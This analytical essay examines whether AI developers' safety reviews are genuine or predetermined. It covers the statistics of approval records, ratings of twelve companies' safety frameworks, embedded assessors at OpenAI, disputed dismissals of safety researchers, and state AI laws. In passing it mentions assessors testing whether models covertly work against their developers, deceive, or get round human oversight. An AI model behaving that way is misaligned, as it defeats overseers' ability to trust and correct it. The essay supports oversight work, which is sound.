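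A run of approvals is much weaker evidence if engineers fix problems before the final review, as developers say they do. Suppose that 20% of models start out bad enough to refuse, and that engineers repair three quarters of those before the board sees them. Only 5% of the models that reach the board then deserve refusal, and by the same formula, the evidence from 20 approvals in a row falls from 33 to 1 to about 2 to 1. To get back to 33 to 1, the board would need to approve about 85 models in a row, and no AI developer is likely to release that many major models soon.

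The calculation can go badly wrong if it ignores this filter, as the surveillance court shows. If 5% of the court's 250 final applications in 2025 had deserved refusal, a record of no refusals would be about 27,000 times as likely from a court that never refuses as from one that refuses 80% of bad applications. Yet when drafts are counted, the court refused three applications outright and 15 in part. The error is in the 5% assumption, because hardly any bad applications were left by the final stage.

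The formula gives the same result whether engineers fix a model because they think the board would otherwise refuse it or would have fixed it anyway. The board deserves credit for its clean record only in the first case. A count of the changes the board asked for, like the one the surveillance court began in 2013, would help show which case it was.

The formula leaves out two other complications. First, real boards sometimes refuse safe models, which makes a clean record less likely from an honest board. If 5% of models deserve refusal and the board wrongly refuses 2% of the good ones, the evidence of rigging from 20 straight approvals rises from 2.3:1 to about 3.4:1. Second, reviews are not fully independent, because a board that has no test for some danger will miss it every time. An honest board with such a blind spot can approve many bad models in a row, so its clean record is weaker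 evidence of rigging, although the blind spot still leaves people at risk.

### Refusals that management wanted

A single refusal disproves the simplest accusation, that a board approves everything. A more realistic suspicion is that the board refuses only when management wants it to. If executives have privately lost faith in a product, a captive board will turn it down and so will most fair boards, which means the refusal does almost nothing to distinguish them.

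The result is quite different if executives are determined to launch. A fair board might still refuse a bad model four times out of five, while a captive board might do so once in fifty. With these illustrative numbers, one refusal against management's wishes is 40 to 1 evidence that the board is fair, which is stronger than the 33 to 1 evidence against a board from 20 approvals in a row.

The tribunals cleared 38 detainees, but McGarrah's office reviewed every finding and could send back any it disliked, so those 38 are the findings it was willing to accept. Abraham's panel ruled against the wishes of its superiors, and its finding did not stand. An outsider can learn more from what happened to that one finding than from the 38 clearances together.

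The court in the whaling case reasoned in much the same way. It did not treat the United States' withdrawal of its request in 1996 as evidence that NOAA was still open to changing course, because the government had withdrawn the request for lack of votes, not to reconsider the environmental effects. For the same reason, the two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested would mean more if management was known to have resisted them.

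### How the signs performed

The table ranks the signs by how well they separated fair reviews from predetermined ones in the four cases.

| Sign | How it did | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| A second review after an unwelcome finding | Strong: officials at Guantánamo reopened findings for detainees, and a new panel reversed at least two | New evidence or a changed product, or a habit of reopening approvals too |
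| A binding commitment before the review | Strong: it was enough to invalidate the whaling assessment | A clause that makes the commitment depend on the review |
| No outside check | Moderate: litigation committees favoured dismissal more where courts deferred to them | Companies may use committees for weaker claims in those states |
| Dependent members | Moderate: litigation committees leaned towards colleagues in the larger study, but Abraham's panel defied its superiors | Members with secure careers elsewhere |
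| No binding power | Weak: the tribunals officially had the power to decide, and it did not protect their findings | Proof that the body has used its power against management |
| A high approval rate | Weak: it made the surveillance court look worse than it was and the tribunals look better | A count that starts with first drafts |

None of the four cases tests whether an organisation changed its rules just as they were about to bind.

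The two strongest signs are that officials reversed a finding by convening a new panel, or that they signed a contract before the assessment. An outsider can draw a conclusion from a single case of either. Drawing one from the approval rate requires a long series of cases and a guess about how many of the proposals deserved refusal.

Both signs can still mislead. A company may have a second group of experts check a finding because the first group made a mistake, and a contract may contain an exit clause that the public has not seen. The signs are most useful alongside resistance, for instance if the first reviewers stood by their objection or the company refused to renegotiate the contract.

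Their main drawback is that organisations rarely publish the evidence. Abraham learned of al-Ghazawy's second hearing from a document that the government had to file in court. NOAA's agreement with the Makah was easier to find because the assessment mentioned it, but campaigners still had to sue before anyone with authority compared the dates of the agreement and the assessment.

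## What outsiders can check: published rules, assessors, audits and whistleblowers

Lawsuits revealed the second hearing at Guantánamo and the two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) requested. Usually there is no lawsuit, so outsiders have to rely on what developers publish, what they show to visiting researchers, what employees are willing to say and what the law makes companies disclose. The published rules are the easiest to obtain but show the least about how boards deliberate.

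### Scoring twelve rulebooks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues, working at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies. They adapted 65 criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and marked each company from 0 to 100% on each. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, two others checked it for consistency, and the team published its reasons for all 780 marks.

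Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. The standard was deliberately demanding, so a low mark doesn't show that a company is unusually careless. The gap between the typical company and the best existing practice is more informative. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best rule any of the twelve had already adopted on each point would score 75%. Most developers could therefore improve their oversight a great deal by adopting rules that other developers already have.

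Independent checks on executives were especially scarce. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25% for oversight by a board or its risk committee. All twelve companies scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The study measures what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what they do. It can also give a company credit for a body with little power. For example, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) earned 90% as an advisory committee, though leaders can decide without it. Stelling and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving OpenAI only 50% for having someone who can challenge management. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third.

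### Five developers where executives keep the decision

The table combines their marks with what METR's comparison reports about who decides.

| Company | Who decides on a release | Clear go/no-go procedure | Internal audit | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Unclear: "corporate governance bodies" review changes to the rules | At least 50% | 10% | 12% |
| Meta | A leadership team | 75% | 0% | 15% |
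| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Amazon | Senior leaders | 75% | 0% | 21% |
| xAI | Vague | 10% | 10% | 16% |

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon explain fairly well how executives reach a decision, but not who could stop them. All five companies scored 10% or less for board oversight. Google DeepMind doesn't specify whether its governance bodies advise or decide. Microsoft comes closest to an independent check because its framework is subject to internal audit, but the auditors might look only at whether staff followed the procedure.

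Two episodes at xAI in 2025 are more revealing than the marks. In July the company released Grok 4 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card, although it had promised to share test results. A draft of its framework had set specific danger thresholds, but the final version, published in August, left them out. By then, Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests had exceeded the draft's thresholds. It looks as if xAI dropped the thresholds just as they were about to constrain it. In xAI's defence, a draft is not a promise, and companies publish drafts so that they can change them. A log of changes with reasons would have let outsiders judge whether this one was justified. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened commitments without clear justification.

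The marks are for the companies' 2025 rules. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, so its 49% for governance, the highest of the twelve, is for a policy no longer in force. Any of the other companies may also have revised its rules. The legal position of all five has changed too, because California has been able to seek fines since January 2026 from large developers that break their own frameworks.

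### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outside testers used to receive a model and little else. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had given them early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Assessors have to work inside the company to examine those procedures and controls.

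On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work on the company's premises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the descriptions of most of their tasks.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
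| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, after redactions |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Findings, after redactions |
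| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar faults | One report, with nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |

These tasks cover models, tests and monitors, but not how SAG or the SSC reaches a decision. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* comes closest, listing safety case documentation among the material Transluce staff may read. Those documents could show what information reviewers had, but not whether they objected or whether executives had already decided.

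Conversations with staff could reveal whether executives had overruled a review, but these conversations are tightly restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee could not report an overruled review to them without the company's knowledge. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

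Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily invited credible assessors, but rightly thought that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

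### Disputes and redactions

Transluce has published the fullest account of its terms with OpenAI. Its pilot lasts six weeks from early December 2026. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises it with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the executives and the SSC and, if that isn't enough, to the committee directly. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the report, but Transluce may tell readers if the cuts affected its conclusions. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI also can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

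The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging restriction, because outsiders know least about how developers decide whether to use models internally. Under these terms, Transluce could find a serious problem with such a model and not be allowed to tell the public.

It could tell the SSC, though, which receives the unredacted report. The committee otherwise depends on OpenAI's staff for technical evidence, so the agreement gives its part-time directors a second source that executives have not edited. This may be the most useful part of the arrangement, even though outsiders won't see it. If the committee disclosed how many disputes reached it and how many it decided in the assessors' favour, outsiders would have some evidence of whether it is willing to overrule management.

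### Auditing the decision as well as the model

Several proposals from 2026 would take outside scrutiny further. Apollo wants assessors to have the same access as employees throughout development. Transluce plans to place staff inside more developers and will document their working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whole companies instead of single models, in an exercise designed to be repeated periodically. The participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models and private information about how they monitored AI, then approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

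Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI published four priority areas and seven principles in September. One of the principles is that developers should have time to fix findings before publication. This delay is sensible if an assessor has found a hole that attackers could use. It makes less sense if the finding is that executives released a model before its review had ended, because nobody can fix that afterwards and a long delay would mainly protect the company's reputation.

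These proposals mostly concern whether models and safeguards are safe. To find out whether a review's outcome was predetermined, an auditor would ask when the reviewers received the test results, whether anyone had already promised the model to customers, and what happened to each objection. Much of this work requires skill with records rather than expertise in machine learning.

Some companies have promised audits that could cover such questions. G42 committed to annual outside checks of whether it follows its framework. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a check roughly once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Stelling and colleagues consider this limit a weakness because the auditors would not assess whether the safeguards work. A procedural audit would still detect a review that finished after the decision it was meant to inform.

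Companies could also employ internal auditors, as banks do, who report to the board and have no part in the decisions they examine. They would be there all year and could read minutes and messages that a company would never show outsiders. Their reports would reach directors without passing through the executives, avoiding the problem Tasha McCauley described on OpenAI's old board. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon were among the seven companies that scored zero on internal audit.

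There are reasonable objections to internal auditors. The company pays them, they may not understand the technical evidence, and they add another layer to a process that executives already find slow. The board may ignore them. Their reports would normally stay private, so the public would benefit only indirectly unless the board published a summary. Even so, auditors whom only the board could appoint or dismiss would be harder to pressure than SAG's members, who depend on OpenAI's leaders for reappointment.

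### The three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, Korbak as METR's technical contact. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. All three were therefore among the employees who could have told outsiders the most about how OpenAI checks its models.

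On 8 October the three published an open letter to the SSC, SAG and another OpenAI body, the Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI replied the next day. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), OpenAI described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

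The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He regarded that communication as his job. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Korbak and colleagues write that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. All three deny leaking to The Information for its September article about Astra.

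No one disputes that OpenAI dismissed them, that they worked on safety, or that the company gave the handling of information as its reason. Wang confirms that she opened an email she should not have seen. The public doesn't know what else the investigation found, who carried it out, or whether OpenAI has treated other employees the same way for similar conduct.

The two sides disagree most directly about the rules. OpenAI called its policies clear, but the letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and its policies as "being developed in real time". Both could be right if OpenAI had a clear general policy and was working out exceptions for METR as it went along. Dated copies of the policy and any exceptions would help settle this without exposing the sensitive information.

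The case for retaliation rests largely on who the researchers were and when they lost their jobs. There is also evidence against it. The researchers had feared that the dismissals would end OpenAI's partnership with METR, but OpenAI signed its agreement with METR less than six weeks after the letter. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had also signed a petition on pacing AI development, which suggests that open disagreement had been common. The researchers had heard rumours that they had shared a memo meant for the board, and they write that nobody ever put this to them. OpenAI would do well to answer this procedural complaint, because if the allegation played any part in the decision, the researchers were dismissed without a chance to respond to it.

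Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they probably made other staff more cautious, as Ryan Beiermeister's may have done in January. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. The November rules on approved contacts partly do this, but they are stricter than the researchers wanted.

### No appeal against a release

No developer is publicly known to let staff appeal a decision to release a model. Anthropic and G42 both scored 90% for encouraging employees to speak up, but Anthropic's channel is for reporting breaches of its policy. An employee who thinks executives followed every rule but still made a dangerous decision has no formal way to have it reconsidered. OpenAI's board can reverse a release, but employees have no published right to bring a case to it.

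Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, can now take a dispute about a redaction to the company's Safety and Security Committee, which is a better route than employees have. OpenAI could give safety staff a similar right to take an objection to the committee, which would have to answer in writing within a few days. One determined employee could then hold up every launch, but OpenAI could avoid this by requiring several signatures, or by letting the release go ahead while the committee considers the objection. The second option would be much weaker, because to uphold an objection the committee would have to withdraw a product that customers were already using.

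### What the laws would reveal

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, including for models they use internally. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how it reviews risk assessments when it decides to release a model. A company can meet this requirement by describing the procedure, without reporting how any review turned out.

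SB 53 also protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Reports made through it go to the company's officers and directors, but not to the public. The law doesn't clearly protect an employee who speaks to an outside evaluator, and Korbak says he lost his job for doing that.

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI assesses the risks of models it has released. It assesses internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets round human oversight. A model that reviewers stop before release may therefore never go through most of the process the framework describes.

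New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. An incident report might prompt questions about the internal safety review, but only after something has gone wrong.

Outsiders could learn more from the Illinois law, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to decision records could see refusals, conditions and overruled objections. How much the public learns will depend on whether the auditors examine those records and what they publish.

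In the European Union, developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Signatories are also expected to assign responsibility for overseeing risk and for independent assurance, and to send the AI Office a report on each model explaining how they decided to go ahead. Of the four sets of rules, this comes closest to requiring an account of the review itself. But the account goes to a regulator, and because it covers a decision to proceed, a company that withheld a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1, might never have to write one.

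None of the four clearly requires a company to tell the public that its reviewers refused a model, delayed it or disagreed. The public will still learn about most reversals only if the company announces them or somebody leaks them.

### Whether anyone can enforce a promise

The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows how hard it is to hold a company to its published rules. The two sides disagreed about which safeguards the company's framework required, and OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

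SB 53 can make a broken promise illegal, but only California's attorney general can sue over it. The Midas Project could complain about OpenAI, but it could not make a judge decide what OpenAI's wording meant. According to Stelling and colleagues, it is also legally unclear what counts as a violation. Even a successful case might not deter much, because the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake at the restructuring implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion, or half a million times the maximum fine for one violation.

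The Midas Project could make its complaint partly because OpenAI's framework, which scored second of the twelve, had a rule about safeguards that was specific enough to check. If regulators fine companies for breaking specific promises but not vague ones, lawyers will advise their clients to write vaguer frameworks. Regulators could reduce this incentive by setting a minimum level of detail. They could also require a company that finds its own wording ambiguous to publish its interpretation before releasing a model that depends on that interpretation.

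### What developers could publish

Developers have good reasons to keep the deliberations themselves private. Attackers would learn from a full record of a safety review which safeguards the testers had defeated. Rivals might learn about training methods and launch plans, and Anthropic has argued that some of its research data could speed up other developers. Reviewers may also be less frank if they expect their doubts to become public, or executives may settle matters in conversation and keep concerns out of the written record. Judge Kleinfeld made a similar point about officials in the whaling case.

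These reasons are much weaker when applied to counts and dates. Zico Kolter told a court that his committee had formally requested two delays, and he did so without revealing what any member had said. A developer could publish the following once a year, checked by an outside auditor:

- **Reviews:** how many models entered review before internal use and before release, counted from the first submission.
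- **Outcomes:** how many the reviewers approved unchanged, approved with conditions, delayed or refused, and how many the developer withdrew after an objection.
- **Dates:** for each released model, when the company first committed to a launch date, when the final tests ended, when the review ended and when the first users got access.
- **Repeat reviews:** how often the company took an unchanged model to different reviewers after an objection, and how often it did so after an approval.
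- **Objections:** how many formal objections came from staff or assessors, how many reached the board, and how many led to a change.
- **Rule changes:** which rules the company loosened while a model they would have affected was in testing.

This would disclose little, as an invented entry shows: "Model C. Launch date set 2 March. Tests ended 20 March. Returned with two conditions 24 March. Approved 9 April. Released 14 April." Readers would learn that the reviewers had sent the model back and that the company had set a launch date before the tests ended, but nothing about the tests themselves.

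Companies could still manipulate the figures. Reviewers might attach trivial conditions to look strict, or staff might submit a weak first draft so that the review appeared to improve it. An auditor would have to separate substantive changes from corrected typing errors, as the surveillance court did. Because there are only a handful of major models a year, rivals might also work out which one had problems. Publishing the figures six months late would reduce that risk, and the dates would be just as useful for checking whether the decision came before the review.
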